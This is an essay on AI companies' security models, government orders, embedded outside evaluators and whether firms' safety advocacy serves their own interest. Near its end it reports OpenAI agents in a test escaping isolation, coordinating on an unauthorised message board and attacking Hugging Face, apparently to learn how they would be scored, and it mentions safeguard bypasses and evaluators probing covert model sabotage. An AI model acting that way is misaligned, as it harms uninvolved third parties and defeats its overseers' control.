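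Outsiders could check some of this. The developer Simon Willison looked up the OpenBSD repair in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers* (Willison, 2026) also quotes the maintainers of two widely used programs, who had noticed that AI-written reports of flaws were no longer mostly nonsense. Their remarks make Anthropic's warning more credible but also suggest that people were already finding real flaws with other models.

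For many flaws that were still unrepaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but changing a single letter of the document produces a different code. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written the same details in April. Until then, readers can't tell whether a flaw is serious or even real. Anthropic tied publication to a fix rather than a date, so a slow software maker could delay it indefinitely.

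Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners were to share lessons with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

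By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

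Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 100,000, the roughly 200 members of Glasswing would be 0.2% of them. A hospital outside the scheme benefits when a member repairs shared software such as Linux, but it gets no help with programs it wrote itself. Four of the named partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They run so much of the world's software that any sensible list would probably include them. But Anthropic chose the members, and its announcement described no way for a rejected organisation to appeal.

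Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic admitted so few users to Mythos because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. It charged five times as much for Mythos as for Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model until then, so Mythos was presumably expensive to run. The flaws would be real even if computing power was short. Others thought the restriction was a publicity stunt. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution to prove justified this time.

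AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, tested whether finding these flaws required Mythos. It gave eight smaller models, some of them cheap and open, code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight spotted a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant passage, while Mythos had searched whole programs. Suppose a program has 10,000 passages and one serious flaw, and a small model recognises the flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound passages. A person using it would have to sort the real flaw from about 500 false alarms.

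AISLE's test also covered less of an attacker's work. According to Anthropic figures that Willison quotes, Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The two sets of results are compatible because inexpensive models could by then recognise a flaw in a short passage of code, but few models could exploit one well.

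Finding flaws also proved much easier than repairing them. By June, Anthropic thought the bottleneck was checking, disclosing and fixing the flaws such models found. In November the security firm VulnCheck, in a critical review, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although the ledger may lag behind the repairs.

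OpenAI instead let security workers apply for access by proving who they were, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026. In April OpenAI said it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered them a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. This approach is fairer to small companies and lone researchers, but it makes selection a weaker safeguard. If one approved user in 1,000 is malicious, a group of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one, and a group of 5,000 has a 99% chance. A provider that admits thousands therefore has to rely mostly on monitoring how they use the model.

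Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In October 2026 it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify, and it placed Glasswing's members in one of them. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind, but Anthropic still ran the October scheme itself.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. Within ten days it had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models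 for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The Commerce Department issued the order in an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department uses such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but it had never used one so broadly. The order was not public until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

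Officials did not describe the danger in detail. They cited rules on foreign military intelligence and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Anthropic understood that the officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

If so, they had reason to worry. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was better than almost any human at exploiting software, and had conceded that somebody would probably find a general way around the safeguards eventually. A hostile intelligence service could do lasting damage within days, whereas Anthropic could switch a model back on whenever officials were satisfied. The government may also have had information it could not share. But this argument, like Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case, leaves out how likely the harm is.

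Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Government and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer could promise perfect safeguards, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law that set out a "transparent, fair, clear" process.

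Anthropic's argument about the demonstration itself is persuasive, because such a trick adds little risk. But the government had presented its evidence only verbally, and Anthropic was responding to a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic could not rule out that officials knew of something worse.

The government's choice of remedy is harder to defend. A ban on foreigners could not stop an American criminal from using the same trick, and it shut out defenders in friendly countries along with spies. If the safeguards had failed, requiring Anthropic to repair them would have addressed the problem more directly. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department may have had no tool except a private order to one company, because there were no broader safety rules for AI. It was also unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a political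 motive, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable receive its answers without seeing its weights or code. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

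The government's best reply is that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, as Anthropic itself had complained. However, a skilled engineer can similarly reconstruct a program's source code, with much effort, from the version that a computer runs, and the existing export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

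A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, before the courts could settle whether access to a model is an export. The judges who sided with Daniel Bernstein in 1999 had objected to export licensing without clear criteria, and the Commerce Department's letter gave none. The episode offers little reassurance to people who would rather trust an elected government than a company with such decisions, because the government withdrew two models worldwide without telling the public why, whereas Anthropic had at least published its reasons for withholding Mythos.

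### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised a different kind of check, in which Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to report key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. One source said that the facts a company most wants to protect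 are often those outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

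Three weeks later, METR published its first results under these terms, from a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, much as they would with the public log that Navaie proposes. They still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which is a lot to ask because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

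METR was free to disagree with Anthropic, and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation.

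Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. This last objection is the most serious, because METR can publish a warning but, unlike a bank supervisor, has no legal power to make Anthropic act on it.

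OpenAI announced its evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a limited subject.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, and how well its monitoring works |
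| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Goodfire will publish some findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work.

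This is less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

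Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of Apollo's reports, but it could keep out an employee's account of a hidden accident if OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo had no other proof. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined, and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

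All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and a company can decline to submit a model for review, as Anthropic did in the UK. Funding is also a problem, because Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better. Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to legal standards and can face penalties for a careless audit.

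The White House has begun to set some common rules. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI) and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the accord is voluntary. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before those standards are settled.

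## Whether AI companies' conduct fits the charge of self-interest

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The next month Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately urged European officials in 2022 not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under their planned AI law. This lobbying is evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted heavy rules to keep out rivals. It also suggests that OpenAI didn't sincerely want regulation, unless it thought this rule was a bad one.

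The charge of self-interest has three versions: companies exaggerate the danger on purpose (strategic), they believe in it because it suits them (motivated), or safety rules help the leading companies regardless of anyone's intent (structural). Most of the evidence is relevant to only one or two of these.

### Three state bills

Lawmakers in California and New York have passed three bills on the most advanced AI models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

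| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train a model | Over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | $100 million in training costs as passed, similar to SB 53 after changes |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Supported it after the changes |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Criticised it as passed, supported it after the changes |
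| Google | Opposed | No public endorsement | No public endorsement |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | An industry group it co-founded opposed it |

Ordinary start-ups fall below all these thresholds, so the bills offered the leading companies little protection from small competitors. The companies' responses are therefore weak evidence of whether they would seek such protection, but better evidence of whether they would accept a burden that fell mainly on themselves. In 2024, three of the four would not. This fits the strategic version of the charge, and also the motivated version if the companies believed their objections. They argued, for example, that Congress should regulate AI instead of the states, and Meta said that SB 1047 would discourage open models.

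Anthropic did better on this test, but not perfectly. It asked California lawmakers to remove most of the state's power under SB 1047 to act before any harm occurred. After they made some of the changes it wanted, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53 mostly required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such plans, so it gave up little by endorsing the bill.

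In June 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic objected that fines under the RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that the bill didn't apply to them. Clark's objection fits the charge of self-interest fairly well, because the bill's threshold already excluded smaller companies.

A threshold that spares small firms weakens the structural charge, but it can also make the law less effective. Newsom explained his veto of SB 1047 partly by saying that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

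### A plan to slow down together

On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the leading companies improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Under his three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

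The agreement among companies is the part that would most clearly help incumbents. Amodei writes that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He reasons, sensibly, that no developer will slow down if it means losing to a rival. But an agreement that preserves everyone's commercial position helps the leader most, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

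A hypothetical example shows why a sincere company and a cynical one might both propose slowing down together. Suppose two companies each have $30 billion in annual sales and spend $20 billion a year racing to improve their models, which leaves each with $10 billion. If one halves its spending alone and loses half its customers, it is left with $5 billion. If both halve their spending and keep their customers, each is left with $20 billion. The example fits both Amodei's claim that a company can't afford to slow down alone and his critics' claim that companies would profit from slowing down together.

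Whether a limit protects the leading company depends largely on whom it covers. If a leader is six months ahead of a challenger and only the leader slows to half speed, the challenger catches up in a year. If both slow to half speed, the challenger needs a year to reach the leader's present position, and the leader will have advanced too. A limit that applied only above a high level of ability would let challengers close the gap, so a leader's support for one would be good evidence against the strategic version of the charge.

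OpenAI followed on September 21, calling for international technical standards led by the United States. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also reportedly planning their own standards body, which critics feared would leave out smaller companies and developers of open models.

An American antitrust case shows how companies can misuse the process of setting a safety standard. In 1980 the makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wires in buildings, learned that a private safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. They argued that plastic conduit was unsafe because it gives off toxic fumes when it burns. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian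 Head, Inc.* that recruiting voters in this way was not immune from antitrust law. A standard for AI could be misused in the same way if the companies it governs supply most of the votes. Gomez, the head of Cohere, has made a similar complaint about who would define the rules.

### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

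In July, two other senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, had already proposed a smaller exemption that would let AI companies share information about threats such as distillation. Its sponsors say the ban on price-fixing would stay in force.

Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need a waiver. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most contributors opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Companies can, for instance, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. If they can do what they need without a waiver, asking for one looks either overcautious or greedy, depending on what else they would use it for.

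A waiver that only let companies discuss how to test models for dangerous abilities would do little for their profits. If it also let them agree on when to release those models, it would come close to what the critics call a cartel, even if everyone involved was worried about safety.

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance,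 and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk. OpenAI's policy chief had confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

These are allegations, and publicly expressing agreement does not necessarily create a contract. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that, as of October 3, no court had certified the case as a class action.

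The subscribers don't allege that the companies' fears are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down on its own. Their case is a form of the structural version of the charge, and the companies' sincerity might not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers said that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court would not accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies could reply that they want common safety standards, which the law often permits, but that reply becomes harder to make the more their agreement limits speed.

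The lawsuit gives some evidence against the strategic version. Companies planning to form a cartel using safety as a pretext would have had good reason not to propose it in an essay that mentioned antitrust law.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal government relations, answered the critics a few days after the leak.

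| Clause in the draft | How it could help leading companies | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court | Their models are the likeliest targets | Officials could abuse the power, but the bar should not be so high that nobody uses it |
| A block would require an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | A model could stay on sale despite smaller or less immediate dangers | The figures come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
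| Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they test could pay them | A company could shop for an easy audit | States should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators |
| Federal law would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | They would escape stricter state laws | Anthropic will revise the wording |

The draft would have required the court to give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have tightened the rules later.

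None of these clauses would keep a start-up out of the market. Cheap audits and a high bar for blocking a model would help every developer, although the largest would gain the most. The draft is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic wants heavy rules to crush its rivals, and better evidence that companies will talk lawmakers into weak rules, as most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared.

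Anthropic had an honest reason to fear an unchecked power to block models, since the government had made it switch off two of its own in June without publishing the evidence. Cimino also said that some of Amodei's September proposals were too new to have been drafted as legislation. Cimino compared emergency blocks to urgent action on workplace and chemical hazards, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz would let officials stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He takes the risk of abuse seriously but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

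This looks most like motivated reasoning, since a company that has just suffered from a government order would naturally find the case for judicial review persuasive. Some parts of the draft also count in its favour. Hashim considers its provisions on company security, models that escape control and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has told lawmakers it will rewrite the clause on state laws.

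In November, Amodei (2026) outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such limits would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals, and a revised bill that included them would considerably weaken the charge of self-interest. He also argues that Anthropic can pull the industry towards better practices, and can do so best as the leading company. Somebody who believes that can regard almost any commercial success as good for safety, so motivated reasoning is very hard to rule out, perhaps even for Amodei himself.

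### Distillation and Chinese models

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give 97% to "Canberra" and 2% to "Sydney". A developer who can see these probabilities trains the student to match them by minimizing −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's probability for each word and q is the student's. A customer who sees only the finished answers can still train a student to imitate them. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

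In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 16 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the roughly 15 trillion a developer might use to train a large model. But developers use far less data at the end of training to teach particular skills such as coding, and 16 billion tokens could matter a great deal at that stage. The count alone can't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

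The companies make several complaints about distillation, which differ in how much they concern security. One is that the copies may lack the original's safeguards. This is a security claim, but it applies to any capable model without safeguards, including an American one built without distillation. Another is that distillation lets Chinese developers get around American limits on chip exports, which is a claim about national power. A third, that rivals are selling what Anthropic paid to develop, is commercial. It may be fair, though Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

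The remedy a company seeks can show whether security or sales matters more to it. Closing fraudulent accounts protects both. Safety tests for every model above a certain ability would address the danger without favouring a country or a company. A general ban on Chinese open models would help Anthropic's sales most, as Lambert argues, but criminals abroad could still use the models.

The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a November 20 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive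 infrastructure.

A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers need not send any data to China. But it can't easily tell whether the developer trained the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, so caution about power stations and government work is reasonable. The danger of using such a model to sort restaurant reviews is less clear. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to analyse its break-in.

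The chairs also recommended building up American open models. This would address much of the security concern while giving Anthropic and OpenAI more competition at home, so support for it would be a good test of either company's motives. OpenAI has at least released some open-weight models, including GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025.

### Who spends money on the rules

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, including children's safety and privacy, so not all of its spending was on AI.

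Campaign contributions show more clearly what each side wants. The table covers contributions up to February 2026, early in that year's congressional campaign.

| Source of the money | Amount | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | $125 million raised in 2025 | Light national rules in place of state laws |
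| Meta's political groups | About $65 million committed | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20 million | Candidates who favour AI safety rules |

The two groups that favour lighter rules had 9.5 times as much money as Anthropic gave to Public First Action, which also had other donors. This fits poorly with the claim that leading companies are buying strict regulation. Even Brockman, whose company called for safety standards, gave his own money to the campaign for fewer state rules.

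The donors on that side have interests too. Meta has released open models and competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI start-ups, some of which build on free models, but it also owns shares in OpenAI. Joe Lonsdale, the Anthropic investor who warned of an oligopoly, was another early backer of Leading the Future.

Anthropic's gift to Public First Action does not clearly support either side of the argument. The group favours limits on chip exports, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. It also opposes overriding state AI laws without a strong national standard, and eight months later Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some of those laws.

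In The Alpena News, Erickson also counts charitable money. He says Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. If that figure is right, it is far more than everything in the table. But much of the giving in this field pays for technical research, and a donor who feared AI before investing in it might do the same.

Money is only one way to influence a law. Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence laws. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned controlling information. Interviews with selected experts can't show how often each method works, but these counts suggest that an essay read by every senator's staff may matter more than a few million dollars of lobbying, and by that measure Amodei has been more successful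 than his company's budget implies.

### Warnings that cost something

Some people have warned about AI at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the industry was "gambling with our lives". Erickson suspects an organised campaign, because groups funded by Tallinn helped spread Coxon's message. Even if those groups did help, a company about to sell shares had little to gain from a departing researcher accusing it of recklessness.

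Academics have less to gain from rules that protect the leading companies. Yoshua Bengio, whom LeCun accused of helping those companies, has advised people who care most about safety to leave those companies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and found that between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction. Few of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Still, the companies did not invent the concern. That weakens the strategic version of the charge, though a company can exaggerate a danger that other people sincerely believe in.

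The companies have also made some sacrifices. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which one executive expected to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a real sacrifice but an imperfect test of self-interest, because it also denied the technology to competitors. Withholding Mythos Preview is better evidence against the charge, because it delayed sales without obviously hurting a rival. The June order is different because Anthropic didn't choose it. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces that order to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

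ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Such a delay can be expensive, but OpenAI might have struggled to sell its shares anyway because its agents had recently attacked another firm.

That attack, in July 2026, is the best evidence that the warnings have substance. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws, and some of them broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

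Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small. But the agents pursued a goal by means their developer had not allowed, as safety researchers had long predicted. The incident also damaged OpenAI's reputation, and California sued the company in November. Other companies have had milder incidents. According to Mills, Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three real companies' systems during a test in May, and Amodei acknowledges incidents at Anthropic.

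This weakens the strategic version more than anything else in the record, because outsiders could confirm that the danger was not invented. It weakens the other two much less. Amodei could be right about the accident and still prefer remedies that suit Anthropic, and a rule inspired by a real accident can still favour large firms. He also went well beyond the accident when he warned that a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. Some security experts have called that far-fetched, according to Mills.
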